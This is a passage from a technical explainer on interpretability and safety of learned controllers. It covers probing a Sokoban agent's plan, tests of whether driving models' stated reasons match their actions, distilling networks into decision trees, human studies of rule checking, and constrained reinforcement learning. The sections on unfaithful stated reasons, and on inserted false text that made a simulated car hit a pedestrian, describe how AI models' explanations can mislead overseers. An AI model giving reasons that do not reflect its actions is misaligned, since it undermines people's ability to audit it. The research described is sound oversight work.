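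A driving network could learn a similar rule. Suppose drivers slow down near schools, so their logs contain few collisions there. The rule "collisions are unlikely near schools" would be true of the logs and easy to read. But a car that relied on this rule and didn't slow down would remove the reason for the low risk.

### Explanations that are hard to compute

Even if every feature has a clear meaning, it can be hard to find a short explanation for a single decision. Imagine a car with five yes-or-no sensors, weighted 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, that brakes if the weights of the active sensors add up to more than 6. All five are active, so it brakes. A short explanation would be the smallest set of sensors whose readings force the car to brake whatever the others read. The two sensors with weights 5 and 4 are enough, because their weights add up to 9, and no single sensor has a weight above 6. In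 a linear model like this one, a program can find such a set quickly by ranking the sensors by weight.

In a network with several layers, the influence of one sensor can depend on the readings of all the others, so there may be no fixed ranking of the sensors by influence. With 50 sensors, trying every set of sensors instead would mean testing about 10¹⁵ of them, and testing a set of 25 can mean checking 33 million combinations of the other 25 readings.

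Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied whether cleverer methods could avoid this. They call one class of models more interpretable than another if answering such questions about it takes less computation. The underlying idea, as *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) describes it, is that a model is interpretable if a computer can find an explanation efficiently. Barceló and colleagues proved that, under their definition, linear models and decision trees are strictly more interpretable than neural networks. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held belief that some problems have no efficient solution even though a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. Whether linear models or decision trees are more interpretable depends on the kind of explanation.

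In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the search for a circuit are intractable, and often stay intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest versions can be solved efficiently.

These worst-case results mean that any efficient method must fail on some networks, but those may be networks that training never produces. The results don't show whether a method would fail on a particular car's network, and engineers routinely solve large scheduling problems that are just as hard in the worst case. This leaves room for work such as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. The definition also takes no account of how much a reader can take in, so a linear model with a million inputs counts as interpretable.

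### Inside an agent that plays Sokoban

Researchers can treat a network as a black box, changing its inputs and recording its outputs. This works for any system, and engineers usually rely on it when they copy a network into a decision tree. But two networks can give the same outputs in every test for different reasons, and then behave differently in an untested situation. Researchers can instead analyse the network's parts, by reading the intermediate values it computes and changing them to see what happens.

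In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the second approach to study whether an agent plans ahead, a question that black-box tests had left open. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of how the game works. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it planned ahead, but a collection of learned habits might have produced the same behaviour.

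The researchers first guessed what a plan might consist of. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never.

They then looked for these answers inside the network. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers per square. If g is the list of these numbers, a linear probe gives answer k the score

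scoreₖ = wₖ · g

which means that it multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. Bush and colleagues fitted the weights on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board.

The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when they turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, its routes became more accurate.

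A probe might pick up information that the network contains but does not use, so the researchers also changed the numbers. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally took the short one. They then replaced g with g + wₖ, setting k to "never" for squares on the short route and to the appropriate direction for the start of the long one. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the agent then solved by the long route, and the percentage when they added random numbers of similar size instead.

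| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random numbers | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

This is good evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan, especially for its own path. The experiment also shows that researchers can find a rule even when it isn't stored in a separate part of the network, since both concepts use the same 32 numbers and appear in all three layers. But a probe can only find a concept that researchers think to look for, so it would miss one that nobody thought of, which was the worry about the pneumonia network. Sokoban also made the concepts easier to find, because this network's layers have the same grid as the board. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a simple version of Pac-Man and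 in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Models that state their reasons

NHTSA wanted an account in words when it asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind its school-bus violations. Many newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, produce such an account. They take in camera images, generate a sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side", and then output a path.

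A model's stated reason for an action is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful text from useful text, because generating text can improve a model's driving even if the text does not describe how the model chose its path. Text and path can also agree because some designs derive both from the same visual features, with no explicit link between the two, as the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes. Developers usually judge the text by how well the model drives, and *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell what the stated reasons contribute.

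A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the path changes. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained a model to give reasons and then replaced its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene. Its driving score in simulation fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. A second model, which had no camera images and gave no reasons, scored 92.5. Both models received the car's speed, recent movements and route as text, and they apparently extended the car's current motion. When the researchers withheld this information from a model that had camera images and gave reasons, the score fell to 79.2.

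Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four existing models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Any rewording might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to see how far a path could move. On one set of scenes, changing the decision stated by a model called AutoVLA moved its path by an extra 1 to 20 centimetres on average, while blanking the cameras moved it by 2.37 metres. Deleting the text had more effect than changing its meaning.

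Yet when AutoVLA's text stated a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Someone who compared only the text and the path would have judged the text a faithful account of the model's decisions. By contrast, changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision had up to a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, the largest share among the four models, but its path matched the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The measure may explain part of this mismatch, because on a bend to the right a car can edge left within its lane and still end up further to the right.

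Alpamayo's text seems to affect its speed. While Alpamayo 1.5 drove on an empty simulated road, Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead, and after six seconds the model had travelled 20 metres less than usual. They then put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it used its own text. The false text had no effect when there was a stopped car in the lane. Nvidia had trained the model on real roads, and the unfamiliar simulated images may have made it rely on text more than usual.

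If the text influences the driving, correcting the text should help. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to detect when Alpamayo 1.5 was about to make a wrong statement and to guide it towards a better one. The share of correct statements rose from 76 to 90 per cent. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent, though across all 888 drives the reduction was too small to be statistically significant.

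The same method did not help DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. Its statements about whether it was holding an object became much more accurate, but it completed 78 per cent of its tasks instead of 79. With its original text, the gripper moved as stated after 9 per cent of announcements that it would grasp or release something, moved the opposite way after 15 per cent, and hardly moved after the rest. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, since a closed gripper does not need to close again, but the opposite movements are harder to excuse. However, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that the text did steer this model in tasks where the images alone did not determine the goal.

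These results are compatible if a model relies on its text mainly when its other inputs leave the choice open. For example, a car blocking the lane leaves little choice, but a pedestrian at the kerb may leave several options. Nobody has tested this explanation across many models, and at least one result fits it poorly. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons in one scene, and its path stayed the same even when they hid some of its other inputs. Across 13 models, they also found almost no correlation between how well a model answered questions about causes in traffic and how well it predicted paths. But that comparison does not show whether any one model acts on its own reasons.

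An investigator who wants to know why a car passed a stopped bus would therefore have to rerun the scene with altered text and images. The answer would hold only for that version of the software. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo R1 responded to inserted text three to five times more weakly than its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Further training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does.

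## Can learned rules be rewritten in a form people can check?

Engineers can copy a neural network's behaviour into a form that people can read. They record what the network does in many situations and fit a decision tree or a short program to the record. Researchers call this rule extraction or distillation. The copy may replace the network, so that the system runs on the same rules people read. Engineers may instead leave the network in control and use the copy only to explain it, in which case the explanation is wrong wherever the two behave differently.

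### How VIPER copies a network

The simplest way to make a copy is to let the network drive, record each situation with the action it chose, and train a tree on these pairs. But the record contains only situations that the network gets into. Suppose a lane-keeping network never strays more than 20 centimetres from the middle of the lane. If a tree trained on its record makes a slightly wrong choice and the car drifts to 30 centimetres, the tree has no examples from there, so its next choice may be worse and the car may drift further. The car can therefore leave the road even if the tree matches the record almost perfectly.

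An algorithm called DAgger corrects this by letting the tree drive and recording what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches. The data now include the car at 30 centimetres together with the network's correction, so the next tree learns to steer back.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) built on DAgger in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their method, VIPER, also takes account of how much a wrong choice would cost:

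1. Run the trained network and record each situation with the action it chooses.
2. Give each recorded situation s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a). V(s) is the total future reward the network expects if it follows its own policy, and min Q(s, a) is what it expects after the worst available action.
3. Draw a new training set from the record, picking situations in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
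4. Let the tree run, add the situations it reaches to the record with the network's choices, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

In an invented example, a car has recorded 1,000 decisions, 990 on an open road and 10 behind a stopped school bus. On the open road, the network predicts a reward of 100 for its best action and 99 for its worst, so each decision has a weight of 1. Behind the bus, it predicts 100 for waiting and 20 for driving on, so each decision has a weight of 80. The bus decisions are 1 per cent of the record but carry 800 of the 1,790 units of weight. They therefore make up 45 per cent of the new training set, and a tree that gets them wrong fits that set badly.

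These weights come from the network's estimates. If the network did not learn during training that passing a bus is risky, VIPER will give that situation little weight.

Later evidence supports letting the copy control the system during training. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 copies of trained networks. Plain copying did worse than DAgger on both simple control tasks and simulated robots. Some newer work, such as *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), still uses plain copying. It trains its trees only on situations the network visited, to keep them faithful to what the network does. That is reasonable if the network stays in control, but a tree that takes over can drift into situations it was not trained on.

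### What 99 per cent agreement leaves out

Researchers usually score a copy by its fidelity, the share of test situations in which it chooses the same action as the network. A copy with 99 per cent fidelity differs from the network about once every 100 decisions. In a car that makes ten decisions a second, that is about once every ten seconds.

Most of these differences may be harmless, but fidelity doesn't show which situations they occur in. If a stopped school bus is in view in 1 per cent of the test situations, a copy that drives past every bus but matches the network everywhere else also scores 99 per cent.

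Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which the copy with higher fidelity earns less reward. In a simplified version, a robot starts in the middle of a corridor. A side door just before the left end leads to a reward of 30, and the right end gives a reward of 29.5. The network walks left and takes the door. The first copy always walks left, so it agrees with the network at every step until the door, then walks past it and gets nothing. The second copy always walks right, so it disagrees with the network at every step except the last one, but it collects 29.5.

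A copy can also have faults that the original lacks. For a simplified version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes (a node is either a test or a final action) that played perfectly in trials. A computer search then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, though it may have had others that nobody could search for. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of the tree and could then prove that the tree never loses.

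Recent copies of larger systems often match the original much less than 99 per cent of the time. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a network that reconfigures a power grid into a tree with 199 nodes. The tree matched the network's first choice in 78.3 per cent of test situations, or 99.9 per cent when they counted a match anywhere in the top three. They also tried a random forest, which combines the outputs of 100 larger trees. It had 190,628 nodes but matched the network only 63.3 per cent of the time, so a bigger copy isn't necessarily more faithful. Whether the single tree is good enough depends on how much worse the grid runs on a second or third choice, which these match rates don't measure.

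High fidelity can be just as uninformative. In Qian and colleagues' recordings of one agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose the same action every time, so a decision tree with no tests would match the recordings perfectly.

Even a perfect copy describes the network only as it was when the copy was made, so a network that keeps learning would need a new copy after every change.

### How much there is to read

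VIPER's weighting makes trees much smaller. In the full version of Pong, its tree needed 769 nodes to win every point, while a tree made with DAgger needed 7,967. For the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) contain about 1,800 to 4,200 tests for each agent in a team.

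A reader can explain one decision of such a tree easily by following a single path, but checking the whole tree takes much longer. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 possible endings. At two minutes each, a reader would need about 13 hours to check them all, and more than 160 hours for the half-cheetah tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore calls VIPER's trees explainable but not interpretable. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) likewise holds that people can understand a tree only if it is sparse.

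Kohler and colleagues measured both kinds of difficulty without human readers. They rewrote each copy as a plain list of calculations in Python, then measured how long a computer took to choose one action and how much space the whole program took up. Trees were easier than small networks when judged by time, but a small network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged by program size.

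One of their programs shows what "readable" can mean in practice. It drives a car out of a valley by rocking back and forth, because the engine is too weak to climb the slope directly. From the car's position x and velocity v, it computes three scores and takes the action with the highest one:

left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

When the car is near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, and moving right at 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the program pushes right. When the car moves left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the program pushes left. But if the car moves left at less than about 0.009, the program pushes right, against the motion. Even though the program is only three short lines of arithmetic, a reader who ran just the first two tests, which are sensible ones, might wrongly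 conclude that it always pushes in the direction the car is moving.

### Training the readable form directly

A tree trained to copy a network performs badly if it cannot approximate the network well, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out. Researchers have therefore tried to train the tree itself by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because training relies on small adjustments that each change the output a little, but the answer to a test such as "is the tank above 66 °C?" stays the same until the threshold passes the current temperature, then flips.

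Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) get round this problem in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* with a method called SYMPOL. Each test gives a yes or no when the tree acts, but the algorithm replaces that abrupt switch with a smooth curve when calculating how to adjust the tree. The curve shows which way to move each threshold. The finished trees had about 50 nodes on average. In a version of the same valley problem where the car can vary its force, the main rule can be read directly from SYMPOL's tree: accelerate left if the velocity is negative and right if it is positive.

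The table compares trees from both methods with neural networks on the same tasks. Higher scores are better, and the size given for SYMPOL is its average over all tasks.

| Task | Method | Nodes | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | VIPER | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | VIPER | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | SYMPOL | about 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | SYMPOL | about 50 | −323 | −191 |
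| Landing a spacecraft | SYMPOL | about 50 | −57 | 241 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | SYMPOL | about 50 | 0.953 | 0.760 |

Direct training clearly helps. On the pendulum task, Marton and colleagues also copied a network into trees of a similar size or larger, and the best of these scored −854. But the spacecraft result is a failure, since Kohler and colleagues count that task as solved at 200. The trees are seriously limited for cars and aircraft because, as Marton and colleagues acknowledge, they suit tasks with distinct categories, such as the lava grid, better than tasks governed by physical relationships.

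A tree can also score well while straining the machinery it controls. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network balanced a pole with finely graded forces. The tree that copied it had only a few force levels, so it kept the pole up by switching rapidly between them, which would wear out a real motor.

Short programs are an alternative to trees. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved similarly. The resulting programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and adapt more easily to unfamiliar surroundings. In *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas and Aregbede, 2026), a language model writes variants of a control program, and the algorithm keeps whichever works best. The best program for one set of simulated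 tasks also ran on a physical Franka robot arm.

Programs are not always easy to read either. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents this condition as an example of a readable rule for choosing the next job:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

If the condition holds, the scheduler gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. AO stands for the number of operations available and ST for how much their durations vary, so the rule favours long jobs when many operations are available and they take similar times. The condition is easier to read than a network, but it is the same kind of weighted sum as the one-unit heating network at the start of this subject, with more terms.

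### Do people catch the errors?

In an encouraging example from Marton and colleagues, an agent in a grid world had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. During training, the goal was always in the same corner. The finished tree amounted to two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and do not step into lava. The researchers saw at once that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. After they retrained it with random positions, the agent followed a new tree that led it to the goal. Agents controlled by networks had the same flaw, but nobody could have spotted it by reading the networks.

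But these readers had built the method themselves, and the grid world was designed to provoke this error. Someone checking a car would not know which error to expect.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested readers who did not already know what the rules meant. They first reviewed 25 papers from the previous decade that claimed people can easily interpret rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. None of the 25 papers had tested this claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

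They then recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom reported familiarity with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such languages. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a set of rules limiting how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some plan that obeyed them could lose, or whether no plan could obey them. They saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and earned more for correct answers.

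Participants got 45 per cent of the answers right on average, compared with about 33 per cent for random guessing among three options. The format made no significant difference, although they preferred the English text. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The pattern of errors is more worrying than the average, because participants tended to approve the dangerous rules that a safety check should catch. They usually recognised good rules, but when the rules permitted a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

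Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether training could help, using a similar experiment with 55 participants and ten problems each. This time participants could answer only valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50 per cent. One group just answered. Two other groups had to draw three winning paths before they called a set of rules valid, or one losing path before they called it invalid. In one of these groups, the software also rejected any path that broke the rules.

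| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the extra time improved accuracy little, if at all. In the group without feedback, a third of the paths broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. When a set of rules was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to find winning paths, but this didn't help them find a losing one. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

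Unlike Siu and colleagues, Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the bias towards approving rules needs more evidence. There seems to be no later replication. *Scheduling That Speaks* and *DiPRL* (2026), which both train readable programs, leave studies with human readers to future work.

The experiments are limited because most participants were novices who had a single session, and they judged rules for a game, not trees extracted from a network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people found trees easier to interpret than networks. Those findings are compatible with these results, because a form can be easier to interpret than a network and still too hard to check reliably. The rules in the two experiments had fewer than 100 symbols each, so they were much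 smaller than a tree with 769 nodes. Readers seem unlikely to do better with more to read, although neither experiment found a significant effect of length.

Both teams suggest giving people examples to judge along with the rules, and Hurley and colleagues suggest a computer could search for the awkward cases. The Pong tree was repaired this way. A program found the failing position, and people looked at it and decided what to change.

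### Does readability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known defender of the view that models people can check are often as accurate as those they can't. She argues that many models often fit the same data about equally well, and that a simple one is likely to be among them. The pneumonia data support this. The model made of graphs, in which a doctor could find and correct the asthma rule, achieved roughly two thirds of a neural network's small improvement over logistic regression.

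Rudin has also made this case for control, proving with Mansour and Moshkovitz that mazes of a certain class always have a small decision tree that solves them optimally. Kohler and colleagues object that the proof does not show that anyone can read such a tree. The tree's tests can combine several measurements in a weighted sum, so each test may look like the scheduling condition above.

The heating network, for example, started a gas unit whenever the price of electricity in cents exceeded 2.5 times the tank temperature, minus 150. A tree that allows weighted sums needs one test for this rule. An ordinary tree can only compare one measurement at a time with a fixed number, so it must approximate the sloping line with a staircase. To stay within one cent of the line between 60 and 70 °C, it needs 13 temperature bands, each with its own price threshold, or 25 tests in total. The number of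 tests grows quickly with more measurements. This probably explains much of the trouble that small trees have with physical tasks, where the right force tends to change smoothly with speed and angle.

In control experiments, the best form therefore depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues found that the best compromise between score and simplicity was a small network for landing the spacecraft and a tree for Pong. In Pong, the simpler policies also did better than the more complicated ones. None of the copies could solve Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 input numbers, though the largest trees they tested had only 256 endings. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how simple a good policy could be.

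Decision trees are even harder to use with camera images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning. In a table of measurements, each column always holds the same quantity, so "temperature above 66" is a sensible test. But if a school bus moves slightly to the left in an image, a pixel that was yellow may now show the sky. A tree that tested single pixels would need separate branches for every position, distance and kind of light. Even the small images that Qian and colleagues used contain 28,224 numbers.

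For this reason, the successful trees do not take images as input. VIPER's Pong tree received the position and speed of the ball and paddle, and Kohler and colleagues gave their copies lists of objects. Qian and colleagues started from images, but used a network to reduce each one to 16 numbers, which their trees then test. A reader can follow every branch of such a tree without knowing what those numbers represent.

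A driverless car could use the same division, with networks to recognise objects and a readable policy to determine how the car responds to them. People could then check that the policy makes the car wait whenever the networks identify a stopped school bus. They still couldn't read the rules the networks use to identify one, and hand-built methods were far less accurate than learned ones at that task.

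## Can training itself enforce a safety requirement?

Engineers who can't read a network's rules can still influence which rules it learns. In reinforcement learning, the obvious way is to lower the reward whenever the system does something unsafe. The Darmstadt engineers did this by penalizing water at the wrong temperature. The system then trades safety against everything else in the reward, so how safely it behaves depends on the size of the penalty.

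### A robot at a blind corner

Take an invented delivery robot that crosses the same blind corner many times a day. It can cross fast, in 6 seconds, with a 2 per cent chance of a near-collision, or slowly, in 10 seconds, with a 0.2 per cent chance. The designer adds w seconds to the robot's time for every near-collision, and training looks for the policy with the lowest expected total:

fast = 6 + 0.02w

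slow = 10 + 0.002w

If w is 200, the totals are 10 for fast and 10.4 for slow, so the best policy always goes fast. If w is 250, the totals are 11 and 10.5, so the best policy always goes slowly. The best policy switches at a weight of about 222, and changing the weight without crossing that point doesn't affect it.

Suppose the safety requirement allows a near-collision at 0.5 per cent of crossings. Training with a penalty produces a rate of either 2 per cent, which breaks the requirement, or 0.2 per cent, which meets it but makes crossings slower than necessary. At the penalty where training switches between the two, every mixture of fast and slow crossings has the same total, so training does not favour the mixture that gives 0.5 per cent.

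Most real tasks offer more than two options, so the jumps are smaller. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer still can't convert a requirement into the right weight before training. The system learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing useful if it is too large. Even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not limit what happens during training.

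### A limit instead of a price

Ray and colleagues recommend a formulation called a constrained Markov decision process, which separates the task from the safety requirement. At each step the system receives the usual reward r and also a cost c, which might be 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy and d is the limit. R(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises, and C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. A system can have several costs, each with its own limit.

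For the delivery robot, we can treat each crossing as a complete task and set the limit d to 0.5 per cent. If the robot goes fast in a fraction p of its crossings, its risk is 0.2 + 1.8p per cent, which reaches the limit when p is 1/6. The best policy within the limit is therefore to go fast with probability 1/6 at each crossing, which takes 9.33 seconds on average.

A safety engineer would probably reject this policy. Its average risk meets the limit, but every fast crossing carries a risk of 2 per cent, which is four times the limit. The five slow crossings don't reduce the danger to someone who steps around the corner during a fast one.

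The requirement therefore has to state what the limit applies to. The table compares three possibilities, assuming 100 independent crossings a day.

| Limit | Share of crossings that may be fast | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk of at most 0.5% per crossing | 1 in 6 | 9.33 seconds |
| A near-collision on at most 20% of days | about 1 in 79 | 9.95 seconds |
| Risk of at most 0.5% at every single crossing | none | 10 seconds |

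Under the first limit, the robot would have at least one near-collision on 39 per cent of days. Researchers have also studied limits on the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent of days, but most of the algorithms below limit only the overall average.

The difference disappears if the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations practically never happen. Some tasks, such as the delivery robot's, can't meet this limit, because even its slow crossings carry some risk.

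Critics of constrained learning object that it only moves the difficulty from defining the right reward to defining the right cost. Ray and colleagues reply that a separate cost is at least easier to reuse. A robot can use the same cost for hitting people whatever it is building, but a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It keeps the penalty but lets the algorithm set its size. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

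R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where λ, the multiplier, is the penalty per unit of cost. After each round of training, it replaces λ with

max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

For the delivery robot, let λ start at 0 and η be 2,000. The robot always goes fast at first and exceeds the limit by 1.5 percentage points, so λ rises by 2,000 × 0.015 = 30 per round. After eight rounds λ reaches 240, above the switching point of 222.2, and the robot starts to go slowly. Its risk is now 0.3 percentage points below the limit, so λ falls by 6 per round. After three slow rounds λ is 222, just below the switching point, so the robot goes fast again and λ rises to 252. From then on, one fast round alternates with five slow ones.

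Over many rounds, the robot goes fast one time in six, which is the right share. But the policy from each round uses only one speed, so the finished robot always goes slowly or always goes fast, depending on when the engineer stops training.

Neural networks usually change more gradually than this, but they swing back and forth for the same reason. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) attributes the swings to λ responding only after the cost has changed. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) adds that once a policy is within the limit, λ starts to fall and the reward can pull the policy back out. It also suggests a second possible cause, which is that the algorithm relies on estimates of future reward that may be poor for safe behaviour if the policy has spent little time behaving safely.

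CSPO's remedy is an extra penalty that applies only during a violation. The penalty is larger when changing the network's weights has little effect on the cost, and smaller when the effect is large, because a strong correction would then overshoot. SGPC's remedy applies when the estimated future cost of an action is too high. It tests small random changes to the action and trains the policy towards a nearby alternative with a lower estimated cost. This guidance has its own multiplier, which does not fall when the policy becomes safe.

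Another approach is to act before the policy reaches the limit. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a bonus for staying below the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. The bonus levels off so that it doesn't grow too large. In their example, a robot must reach a rock on the far side of a pond. If the bonus kept growing with distance from the water, the robot might stay too far away to reach the rock.

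### Small steps within the limit

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced a method, CPO, that tries to respect the limit at every update:

1. Run the current policy, and use the record to estimate its reward, its cost and how small changes in the weights would affect each.
2. Consider only policies close to the current one, because the estimates become unreliable further away. The measure of closeness compares how likely each policy is to choose each action, and the permitted range is called the trust region.
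3. Among these policies, choose the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the limit.
4. If none of them is within the limit, ignore the reward and choose the one that lowers the cost most.
5. Check the change against the recorded data, shorten it if necessary, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the delivery robot starts by going fast half the time, and each update can change that share by at most 0.1. Its risk is 1.1 per cent, and no policy it can reach in one update meets the limit, so CPO cuts the share to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.2. The risk is then 0.56 per cent, and one more update can meet the limit. The fastest policy that does so goes fast one time in six. CPO moves to that policy and stays there, without the swings of the Lagrangian method.

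This works because the example uses exact risks. With exact calculations, CPO would improve the reward and satisfy the limit at every update. The practical algorithm approximates those calculations and has to estimate the risk from a limited number of trials. At a true risk of 0.5 per cent, 1,000 crossings would produce five near-collisions on average, but any number from one to nine would not be unusual. A policy that breaks the limit could therefore easily appear to meet it.

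Step 4 can also train the wrong behavior, as *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows with a small example. In a version with a robot, the reward lies beyond a room where one action is safe and another is dangerous. The best policy is to enter the room and take the safe action. Early in training, however, the robot sometimes takes the dangerous one, so entering the room raises the expected cost. If the cost limit is zero, CPO keeps lowering the cost and never makes the robot more likely to enter, even though the robot could learn to act safely inside.

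SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring each update to achieve only part of the cost reduction available within the trust region, 75 per cent in the main experiments. The algorithm could use the remaining freedom to raise the reward, so the robot could keep entering the room while it learned to avoid the dangerous action.

### What the benchmarks show

In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such methods. In its 18 benchmark tasks, robots had to do things like reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The layout changed with every episode, so a policy could not memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues also tested algorithms without any safety limit, to confirm that doing the task well did not automatically make a robot safe. They were surprised that CPO, which their colleague Achiam had worked on, performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

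Researchers now use an extended version called Safety Gymnasium, often with a cost limit of 25 per episode. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, this limit permits 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. Wagner and colleagues argue that such a limit makes no sense if a violation means hitting a person. They set the limit to zero and counted the episodes without any violation. The table shows their results for two tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard training algorithms, here combined with the Lagrangian method.

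| Method | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Car Circle: reward | Point Goal: episodes without violation | Point Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 2.4 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 8.7 | 47% | 2.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 13 | 79% | 0.11 |

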